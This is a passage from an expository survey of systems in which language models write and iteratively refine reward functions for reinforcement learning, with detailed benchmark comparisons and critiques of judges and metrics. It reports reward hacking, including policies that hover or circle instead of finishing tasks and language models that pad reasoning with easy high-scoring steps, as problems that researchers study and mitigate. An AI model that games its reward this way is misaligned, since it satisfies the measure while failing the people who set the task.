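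In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a reward that a neural network had learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, circled the goal without arriving. Under a potential-based reward, moving away from the goal would have cancelled the reward for moving closer.

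Intermediate rewards can help, as a small thirst penalty did in the hungry animal's grid world. But every extra term gives the policy something new to exploit, as Yang and colleagues point out, and a larger weight increases the reward for exploiting it.

Another option is to change how rewards combine over time. Yang and colleagues describe work by Cheng and colleagues on language models that earn a score for each reasoning step. Cheng and colleagues traced much of the gaming to adding up the scores. They defined a step's value as the minimum of the future scores instead of their sum, so padding an answer with easy, high-scoring steps gains nothing. This change substantially reduced the gaming.

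### Searching for weights with a language model

Few model-written rewards come with a guarantee, so their weights matter and must be chosen. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes ERFSL, a system that handles weights separately from code. This group is different from the one behind *Text2Reward*. In their test task, simulated mobile units collect data from a network of nodes. The units must avoid collisions, stay inside a border, reach the nodes before their data overflows, and save energy.

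The language model, GPT-4o, first writes one term for each requirement. The system tests each term separately, and a second prompt, the reward critic, corrects any faulty code. Working term by term makes some errors much easier to find, because a wrong sign can look like a wrong weight in the combined results. When the researchers deliberately flipped a sign so that collisions earned a reward instead of a penalty, the critic found the mistake. A Eureka-style prompt, which treated the reward as a whole, changed only the weights, even when it included the sentence "This code contains errors."

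An initialiser then sets the first weights. GPT-4o estimates the typical size of each term and chooses weights that bring the terms to a similar scale. It writes five groups of weights, the first as a starting point and the other four as variations on it. After training, another prompt turns the logs into a short summary. GPT-4o then suggests changes, such as a large cut to one weight or a small adjustment to another, and can combine changes from different groups. This produces five new groups for the next round.

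Xie, Xu and colleagues counted how many rounds of search the system needed to meet the user's requirements, averaged over five runs:

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with raw logs | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales equalised | 0.4 | – | – |
| Scales not equalised | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too high | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

The average of 0.4 and the reported spread imply that three of the five runs needed no search. Of the five plotted groups of starting weights, two already gave trade-offs in which no requirement could improve without another getting worse. The other three did not meet the requirements. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, could not run the initialiser properly but managed the later steps.

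Equalising the scales seems to help, and it takes almost no extra work. The 500-fold test is less impressive than it sounds, because dividing a weight by 5 four times corrects a 625-fold error, and with five groups per round a simple script could try five such corrections at once. The harder part is working out which weight is wrong, and GPT-4o did that from the training summary. The researchers also tried a Eureka-style search that used several rewards at a time. It took small, fairly random steps and tended to raise other weights instead of cutting the energy penalty, but they report no average result for it. With one environment and five runs per setting, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

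### Separating structure from numbers

A reward contains other numbers besides its weights, such as the factor of 5 inside `reach` and the 20 cm threshold in the cube example. Several systems let a language model choose the structure and use a fitting procedure to set the numbers. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), the language model proposes the structure, and the system adjusts the parameters when the reward ranks the robot's attempts differently from the language model. One of the test tasks was picking up a cube.

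Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) took this further in a system called R* (unrelated to the R* used for the best reward in the first section). It keeps a population of rewards made of separate modules. The language model rewrites some of them, and the system also creates new candidates by copying a module from one reward into another, without calling the model. Liu and colleagues also reuse modules in MLREF.

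To fit the numbers, the language model writes several critics, which are small programs that compare two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. The system keeps the comparisons on which the critics agree and adjusts the reward's parameters to match them. The fitting uses a standard formula for preferences:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two stretches. Suppose that in A the arm lifts the cube, with totals of 18 for reach and 10 for lift, while in B it hovers, with 20 for reach and 0 for lift. With a weight of 1 on reach and 0.1 on lift, R(A) is 19 and R(B) is 20, so the formula gives A a 27% chance of being better. If the critics prefer A, fitting raises the weight on lift. At a lift weight of 0.5, R(A) is 23 and A's chance rises to 95%.

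In R*, a comparison counts only if at least three of five critics agree. If critics had only two possible answers, at least three would always agree, so the rule excludes comparisons only if critics can also return a tie. A language model also generates the critics, so they may share its blind spots.

Learning from comparisons may also reward means as if they were ends. Marklund and colleagues show that when people judge short clips partly by what they expect to happen next, the usual way of learning from comparisons can produce a reward that favors states for what is likely to follow them. In their simplest case, with one-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value of a state plus a constant. They did not study R*, but R* fits its parameters in much the same way. If its critic prefers an arm held above the cube to one far away, the fitting could increase the weight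 on hovering.

Li and colleagues report that R* learned faster than Eureka and reached higher final success on eight robot manipulation tasks, and that its rewards beat human-designed ones. That advantage did not clearly carry over to other tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which tested six published methods on four benchmark suites. Five of the methods, including R*, trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the suites, and no other method consistently led the rest.

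That comparison gave R* eight candidates per round instead of its original sixteen, though it also halved Eureka's number. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. A stronger model may pick good enough numbers for the reward by itself, leaving little for the fitting to improve, but the researchers did not vary the model, so their results cannot show whether this is true.

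## How the loop tests and rewrites candidate rewards

It is hard to tell from a reward's code how well it will train a policy, so the loop trains policies with the candidate rewards and compares the results. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) described the version that most later systems build on.

### Eureka's loop

One Eureka search runs as follows:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's code that define its state and action variables. GPT-4 receives this code and a short description of the task, but not the simulator's own reward.
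2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term. Some crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each working reward.
4. The benchmark's own measure of success serves as the selection score F. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores highest in that round and discards the others.
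5. Software writes a text summary of the winner's training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of each term, and of F, at several points during training.
6. GPT-4 receives the winning reward, the summary and a request for improvements, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the search returns the best reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each task could use up to 400 rewards.

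Here is an invented summary for the cube-lifting arm:

| Share of training completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reach` | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| `lift` | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| `hold` | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Success rate (F) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate alone doesn't show what to change. From the other rows, the arm seems to reach the cube and stay there, so GPT-4 might lower the weight on `reach` or add a term for closing the gripper. When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to F alone, the average score on one of their two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%.

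Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered 10 kinds of simulated robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The human-written rewards were a serious baseline because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them, and the training settings had been tuned for those rewards. But Eureka could compare dozens of rewards per search on the task score F, and the final comparison also used F, so the result is good evidence that the loop can raise F.

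Eureka could also start from a human-written reward. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the resulting reward beat both the human's reward and the one Eureka produced without it. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

### Eight rewards from one prompt

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight rewards from one prompt, and all eight passed the checks before training. Each then trained a policy for a million simulator steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst 0%.

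Some of this spread may be luck, because each reward trained only one policy. But in the DoorKey-8×8 experiment described earlier, the choice of draft mattered far more than the training seed. Training a separate policy on each of several drafts and keeping the best draft can therefore help a lot, before the model rewrites anything.

Eureka kept the reward that scored 89% and gave the model a summary of how the values of its reaching, pressing and centring terms had changed during training. It discarded the other seven rewards, even though a reward that fails overall may still contain a useful term.

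### Keeping more than one candidate

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping only the best reward wastes training and can leave the search stuck early. Their system maintains a population of rewards divided into groups called islands. GPT-4 either changes one term of an existing reward (mutation) or combines the best terms of two (crossover). A new reward joins an island only if its score is at least the island's average, and rewards sometimes move between islands.

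In the main version of REvolve, the selection score comes from people comparing videos of the policies. Hazra and colleagues also tested an automatic version, which beat automatic Eureka at driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. They used only two random seeds because the searches required so much computation. One generation of 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, and a search had seven generations.

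Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the rewards in a tree, where each new reward branches off the one it revises. To pick a reward to build on, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest priority:

priority = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ(√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Q reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, rescaled here to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, and the square root gives a larger bonus to branches that the search has rarely tried. If the parent has 8 visits, a branch with one visit gets a bonus of about 2.1 and a branch with four gets about 1.05. The last part, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This helps the search choose between branches when every early reward scores near zero. The factor λ shrinks over time, so later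 choices depend more on Q.

The model then receives one of five kinds of instruction: to change the reward's structure, to change its weights, to borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, to learn from the sequence of revisions so far, or to try something structurally different.

With GPT-4o and 80 rewards per search, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 across seven tasks, compared with 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, training directly on F scores 0 and training on the human-written reward scores 1. Most of RF-Agent's lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The raw scores on that task were 0.11 for the human-written reward and 0.04 for training on F, so the scale divides every method's gain over F by 0.07, which magnifies small differences. Without the cabinet task, the published scores average about 1.34 for RF-Agent, 1.11 for REvolve and 1.19 for Eureka.

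RF-Agent's advantage over Eureka was larger with the weaker GPT-4o mini. With the cabinet task excluded, RF-Agent scored about 1.25 and Eureka 0.83. Gao and colleagues also found a clear advantage on ten two-handed tasks, using GPT-4o mini and up to 512 rewards per search. A careful search may matter more when the model is weak or the task is hard.

A more recent system, R²E (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the model three roles, with separate prompts for proposing unusual rewards, cautiously improving the best reward, and combining two good ones. All three prompts draw on a shared pool of the five best rewards so far. The prompt for unusual rewards produces 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round, but none by the fifth.

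R²E had the highest average in tests on 14 tasks, but the cabinet task again inflates its lead. On the six tasks with normalised scores, R²E averaged 2.49 and RF-Agent averaged 2.15. Without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.36 and 1.26.

### Testing a reward before full training

To save computing time, some systems try to reject bad rewards before training on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called CARD, which writes a single reward per round. CARD trains a policy on the first reward and stores that policy's successful and failed attempts. Each later reward must usually give the stored successes a higher average reward per step than the failures. If it does not, CARD skips training and gives the language model feedback on how the ranking went wrong.

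CARD's policies matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. But its check can miss a flawed reward because it uses the average reward per step, while training maximises the total. Sun and colleagues use the average because episodes often end on success, so a failed attempt lasts longer and can build up more reward. In the first section's example, finishing the hold earns 110 over 80 steps, or about 1.4 per step, while hovering earns 180 over 200 steps, or 0.9 per step. The reward would pass the check even though hovering earns more in total.

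The check also covers only behaviour that earlier policies produced. A strong model may write few rewards that simple checks can catch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a related check, which required a reward to score an expert policy higher than a random one. It rejected none of about 600 candidates.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards for steering a robot through a crowd in three stages, each requiring more computation than the last. The first stage checks, without any training, whether each reward ranks recorded journeys in the same order as a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. The second stage trains small policies for 8,000 steps, and the third trains full policies for 10 million. The language model revises the rewards throughout.

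All the policies below used the same network design and training procedure:

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

EvoNav had the most successes and the fewest collisions, but its robot spent almost twice as much time in people's predicted paths as the robot with the hand-designed reward. Someone who mainly wants a robot to avoid crowding people might prefer the hand-designed reward.

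The approach also depends on the same rewards scoring well in tests that use little compute and in those that use more. Zhao and colleagues point out that the scores at the three stages have similar distributions. This is encouraging, but the distributions could match even if different rewards scored highest at each stage.

### Searching over observations as well

Sometimes a policy fails because its inputs do not present the information it needs in a usable form, so a better reward may not help much. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) present LIMEN, a system that searches for both the inputs and the reward. Each candidate contains one program that computes the policy's inputs from the simulator's state and another that computes the reward. LIMEN groups candidates by the number of inputs and the complexity of the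 reward code, and keeps the best in each group.

On a grid-world task that involved placing one object next to another, the best candidate from LIMEN's joint search over inputs and rewards reached 99% success, while a search over rewards alone reached 19%. On a task in which a robot arm followed a moving target, the joint search reached 45%, perhaps because the inputs became needlessly complicated. Changing only the reward gave 70%, and changing only the inputs gave 0%. The joint search was still the only one that avoided near-total failure on all five tasks.

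The arm task also shows that a noisy selection score can overstate how good the chosen candidate is. LIMEN's best candidate averaged 67% over three training runs during the search, but 45% when Jaswal and colleagues trained it again with ten new seeds and the same number of steps. The highest of 30 noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Results also vary from one search to the next. In five repeats on the hardest grid task, two searches found candidates with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%.

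### Rewriting compared with drawing more drafts

If independent drafts already differ so much, rewriting is useful only if it works better than drawing more of them, and results from the earlier systems suggest that it does. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat one round of 32. Jaswal and colleagues drew 30 independent candidates on each of four tasks, and on every task the best one fell well short of the best from 30 rounds of revision.

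R²E also did better when a similar number of rewards was spread over more rounds. Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of rewards per round on a task in which two robot hands handle a pen. Sixteen rewards in a single round gave 39% success, while 20 rewards over five rounds gave 60%. With more rewards in total, 48 over three rounds gave 65% and 40 over five rounds gave 75%.

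*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found less benefit from rewriting. The researchers ran Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks and varied how they divided a fixed number of rewards into rounds. With 16 rewards, the division made little difference on seven tasks, but on the three hardest, a single round of 16 did worst. With 80 rewards, a single round with no feedback did about as well as five rounds of 16. The single round's average success was 0.01 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and on those three tasks it was 0.04 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

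These findings may be compatible. Feedback seems most useful when good first drafts are rare, either because the task is hard or the model is weak. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for *A Bird's-Eye View*, while GPT-4 wrote Eureka's. LIMEN also had to find suitable inputs, which its model rarely managed without feedback. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared rewriting with extra drafts across several models on the same tasks.

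### Which parts of the loop help

New systems usually change several parts of the loop at once, and their creators usually choose their own tasks and language model, so it is hard to tell which changes matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes BIRD, a benchmark that represents 14 published methods as settings of one shared program. This lets researchers switch a single part on or off, or move it from one method to another.

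In the previous section's comparison of six methods on up to 21 tasks, REvolve led everywhere except on HumanoidBench, where it came behind RDA, which judges policies from images. CARD trained only 4 policies per search and used about a tenth of the other methods' simulator steps. It did worse, but by less than the researchers expected given that difference.

They then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD where possible, on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

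- Testing the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version.
- Summarising the results for the proposer.
- Ranking candidates by task success.
- Including the last four turns of the search in the prompt.

The first of these is useful because a policy can get worse late in training, and it needs no extra information about the task. Even this short list may include a choice that doesn't help, since with 30 tests at the 95% level, about one would look helpful by chance.

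Some well-known ideas did not make the list, including islands, tips on reward design in the prompt, and feedback on individual terms, which had seemed very important in Eureka. Newer models may need less of this help, but the tests could also have missed modest benefits because effects varied a lot between tasks. REvolve's success does not settle whether islands help, because REvolve differs from the other methods in several ways.

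### New rewards and new objectives

Ma and colleagues argue that Eureka can find new principles of reward design. They compared its rewards with human-written ones and found mostly weak correlations, especially on harder tasks. A few of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human-written ones but produced much better policies.

This shows that Eureka did not just copy the human rewards, but weakly correlated rewards can still favour the same behaviour, for instance if they differ mainly by potential-based shaping. The previous section's distance measure ignores such differences, and by that measure newer model-written rewards were fairly close to hand-written ones.

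The loop also shows little sign of moving towards a new kind of reward over time. Later rounds mainly tune the weights of a sum. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the average distance from the hand-written reward barely changed over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, rising by at most 0.06. This is only indirect evidence, because a reward could change a lot while staying equally far from the hand-written one.

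The loop sometimes makes larger changes. In one of LIMEN's tasks, a four-legged robot had to stay near its starting point despite random pushes. An early version of the reward gave credit for being in the right place only if the robot was upright. A later version removed that condition, so the robot also earned reward for recovering while still off balance. The success rate rose from 32% to 55%, although the later version also changed the robot's inputs.

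But even here, the loop found a new way to raise the same success rate. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and LIMEN all change the reward R, but either the measure that defines F stays fixed or people supply the judgements. Anyone who claims that such a loop discovers new objectives is therefore confusing the reward with the purpose it serves.

Adjusting only the weights can still change behaviour completely, as in the previous section's hovering example. A loop that only tunes weights can therefore introduce a loophole, and F will detect it only if the resulting behaviour scores badly.

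### Two simple recipes

The researchers behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also used BIRD to build a better method. They started with RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks where existing methods still had room to improve. The result, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA:

- The proposer describes its plan before writing the code.
- The loop tests the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward.
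- The vision-language model that judges the policy gives a score on a continuous scale, and does so twice.
- The judge sees data from the simulator as well as images.
- The current best reward stays in place until another one beats it.

ERA-U ranks candidates by the judge's score and never uses the benchmark's score during the search. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success test.

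The researchers ranked the two recipes alongside the six published methods, using head-to-head results on all the tasks. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but the researchers do not claim that ERA-U was clearly ahead of REvolve. The order stayed the same when they excluded every task they had used during development. However, older methods had the highest average on 7 of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

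It is hard to tell which additions raised ERA-U's success rate. On the four development tasks, its rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. An earlier configuration with most of the same parts beat RDA by only 0.01. The final version added the choice of policy version, but it also used about three times as many simulator steps, which brought it up to RDA's budget.

Like RDA, both recipes start each new policy from the best one so far, whereas the other methods train every policy from scratch, so some of their lead over REvolve may come from this accumulated training rather than better rewards. Higher scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour, since on the harder tasks neither recipe consistently produced movements that human raters considered natural.

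## What the loop uses to judge success, and what that misses

Every search in the previous section needed some way to tell a good policy from a bad one. That judgement supplies the selection score F, so it decides which rewards survive. It usually comes from one of four judges:

| Judge | What it works from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's success test or own reward | The exact state of the simulator | Anything its programmers left out |
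| People | Short videos | Forces, speeds and anything off camera |
| A vision-language model (VLM) | Still images, sometimes with simulator data | Fine contact, and events between images |
| Metrics that the language model writes | Logs of the robot's state and actions | Anything the model did not think to measure |

### Success tests and benchmark rewards

A success test is often only a few lines of code. In HumanoidBench's package task, a simulated humanoid has to move a box to a target, and the episode ends in success as soon as the box is less than 10 cm from the target, measured horizontally. The test uses exact positions, so the distance is always accurate. But it doesn't check the box's height or speed, so a box flying over the target would pass. It also doesn't check how the robot moved the box, which is easy to throw because it weighs under 3 kg, even though it is 80 cm wide.

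The result can also depend on when success is measured. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, an episode counts as a success if the test passes on at least one step, so an arm that pushes an object onto its target and then knocks it off is still counted as successful.

Some tasks have no suitable test, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the benchmark's own hand-written reward to rank candidates for most methods on three of its four benchmark suites. That reward can have the same loopholes as any other reward.

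### People comparing videos

People can judge qualities that nobody has put into code, such as whether a car drives sensibly. In the main version of REvolve, an evaluator watches two clips of 30 to 40 seconds, picks the better one or declares a tie, and ticks boxes for what went well and what needs work. An Elo system, as used in chess, turns the choices into a rating for each policy, and GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it revises a reward. Hazra and colleagues had ten people compare 20 pairs each in every generation, or about 1,400 comparisons over a full search of seven generations.

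New evaluators then compared the best policies from each search. The versions with human judges rated higher than the automatic versions for both REvolve and Eureka on all three tasks. In driving, REvolve's policy rated 1575 when the search used human judges and 1529 when it was automatic, while a human driver rated 1586.

The human-judged searches also did better on the hand-written formulas that the automatic versions selected for. Selection alone should have favored the automatic versions, so the evaluators' comments probably helped GPT-4 write better rewards.

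Elo ratings are relative, so a policy can rank first without being good enough to use. Evaluators also see only video, which does not show how hard a robot is pressing.

### Metrics the language model writes for itself

If there is no success test and nobody to watch videos, the language model can write the measure too. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, which starts from a written description of the robot and an objective such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". It works as follows:

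1. The language model writes eight rewards. The system trains a policy on each and records the robot's states and actions as a table of numbers.
2. A planning prompt asks the model to reason about what good behaviour would look like and to propose a metric.
3. A coding prompt turns the proposal into a program that calculates the metric and ranks the policies.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has three such programs, called analysers. Each votes for its favourite policy, and the majority wins.

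The system builds the analysers once, after the first round of training, and reuses them in every later round, so the metrics cannot change to suit later rewards.

The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They scored the final rewards with measures of their own, on policies trained with new random seeds:

| Task and measure | Simulator's default reward | Eureka, average run / best run | LEARN-Opt, average run / best run |
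|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 |
| Cart-pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 |

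The average run of either system did worse than the default reward on every task. LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on four of the five, and the researchers recommend running the system several times and keeping the best result. But they identified the best run with their own measures, separate from LEARN-Opt's metrics. A user who had only LEARN-Opt's metrics would have ten rewards and no independent way to choose between them.

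LEARN-Opt beat Eureka most clearly on the cabinet task, but this is weak evidence for LEARN-Opt's metrics, because the researchers attribute Eureka's failure there to a mismatch between the task and the source code Eureka received. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that selected rewards using the researchers' measures instead of LEARN-Opt's own. On new seeds, the average result improved from 5.30 to 7.01 on the ant and from 0.75 to 0.46 on the quadcopter, where lower is better. It barely changed on the humanoid and the cabinet, and got worse on the cart-pole.

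The most direct check of the self-written metrics compared the analysers' choice of winner with that of the researchers' own measure, using 150 sets of results from the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks. Agreement improved with more analysers, up to about three, and fell when each analyser used more metrics.

Each measure in these checks tracks a single quantity, such as speed or distance. Nobody rated the behaviour or compared the metrics with judgements of video. A humanoid that ran fast by flailing its arms would score well on both a self-written speed metric and the measure used to check it. The objectives were also easy to turn into metrics, since "as fast as possible" is almost a metric already. The experiments did not test self-written metrics where they would be most useful, on tasks where nobody knows what to measure.

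Designers can check generated metrics before optimising for them. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which evaluates language-model applications rather than robots, first fits its metrics to examples with known scores. In a test on an airline customer-service agent, it started with five metrics and dropped two because the fit gave them negative weights. Optimising the agent for the other three gave 72% accuracy, and optimising it for the true score gave 68%, a difference well within the noise. The fit used only 25 examples, so it may have dropped a useful metric or kept a bad one.

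### A vision-language model that watches recordings

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that numerical feedback can hide how a policy reaches its goal. The two recipes at the end of the previous section build on their system, RDA.

RDA uses GPT-5 throughout. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with terms for each. After policy training, it scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 based on 20 images from each of three episodes, and explains each score. RDA uses the average score to select the winning reward. Before revising that reward, GPT-5 can also reword one of the subtasks.

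In one task, a robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket. After training on an early reward, the arm picked up the charger, lined it up and then stayed in front of the socket, much like the hovering arm in earlier sections. GPT-5 scored the insertion as 0. Its diagnosis was that the reward for closeness had levelled off near the socket, so pushing further added very little reward. GPT-5 then changed the preceding subtask to require gentle contact with the opening, and the revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. RDA eventually reached a success rate of 0.67 on this task, while Eureka stayed at zero.

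### The package that the robot should have pushed

HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some for the package task. The robot had to walk to the box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to the target.

The robot threw or kicked the box when trained with Eureka's rewards. An early RDA reward led it to lean its torso against the box and push. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5, citing weak and uneven contact, and reworded the subtask to require contact with both hands throughout.

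It also changed how the reward combined the hands. The first reward averaged their contact scores. The new reward took the lower score and multiplied the payments for moving the box by it:

R_forward = (reward for the box's forward speed) × min(left contact, right contact)

The robot now received little reward for moving the box unless both hands were in place. RDA's policy had already reached a success rate of 1.0 after the first round or two, but at that point it scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to about 0.68, an improvement the success test would not have shown.

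The new reward is still a proxy. Its contact scores depend on how close each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face, not on contact force. A hand 10 cm away scores about 0.6, so a robot could earn contact reward by holding both hands near the box while pushing it with its chest.

### Who grades the grader

To measure how well policies followed the instructions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate videos from 1 to 5 and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They call the result alignment. Each task received 60 ratings, covering three training seeds. On 12 tabletop tasks with a robot arm, RDA averaged 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, slightly ahead of Eureka's 0.87 for both. The systems differed more on the four humanoid tasks:

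| Task | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment | RDA success | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

GPT-4.1 gave RDA a perfect score on the basketball task, which should mean that the robot performed every action and reached every goal, but the robot never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues report that the rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Without this task, RDA's average alignment falls to 0.60 and Eureka's to 0.46, so RDA's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

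Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the grader, instead of GPT-5, to reduce bias. But both are VLMs from the same company, and the study includes no human ratings. RDA also selects rewards by a VLM's assessment of the behaviour, while Eureka selects them by success. On the humanoid tasks, each system did better on the measure closest to its own selection score.

To find out which parts of RDA matter, the researchers added them to Eureka one at a time. They used the charger and package tasks, where RDA did particularly well:

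| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + starting from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + analysis of recordings | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The paper attributes most of the gain to visual analysis. But along with the images, GPT-5 receives the reward code and the value of every term at each recorded step, and the prompt includes an instruction to use those values when scoring a subtask. A written diagnosis of the values might therefore have produced some of the gain without any images.

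These values also make the judge depend partly on the reward it is judging. If a contact term is high when the hands are not touching the box, GPT-5 receives that number as evidence of contact.

The benefit of subtasks is uncertain too. In the per-task results, the full system succeeded 67% of the time on the charger task and 100% on the package task. That averages 83%, the same as the version without subtasks.

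### How often VLM judges are right

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot had completed its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

When success is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can pass more failures than successes. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and a half-trained policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts. The judge would pass about 4 successes and 22 failures.

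Accuracy depended mainly on what the judge had to see. Models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a part might stop just short of full insertion, no model scored above 0.60. The evidence can occupy only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by only 2.3 percentage points.

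Navasardyan and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of one strong model, Gemma 4 31B, and found that it tended to default to success when the images were ambiguous. More reasoning did not help. The five models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

FailBench covers only tabletop arms with simple grippers and does not include the strongest current models, so its results may not predict how well a newer VLM would judge a humanoid robot's performance.

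A VLM judge can also be too strict. *OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a system that generates robot videos, compared a VLM judge with human labels on 100 real clips. The judge agreed with the labels on 78 clips, rejecting 90% of the failures but recognising only 66% of the successes. Users therefore cannot assume which way a VLM will err, and have to check the particular model, prompt and task.

The same model can make both errors. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM trained on robot data. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, but 5 out of 5 to one still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to place the toy on. The second mistake would be harmful in the cube task, because almost finishing could earn as much reward as finishing.

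### What two human raters saw

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared benchmark scores with human judgement. Two of its researchers rated 257 clips of policies from automated reward design, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They scored completion (whether the robot did the task) and, on most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected).

The table gives the rank correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores. A value of 1 means the clips are in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relationship.

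| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple movement and control) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (robot care for a person) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

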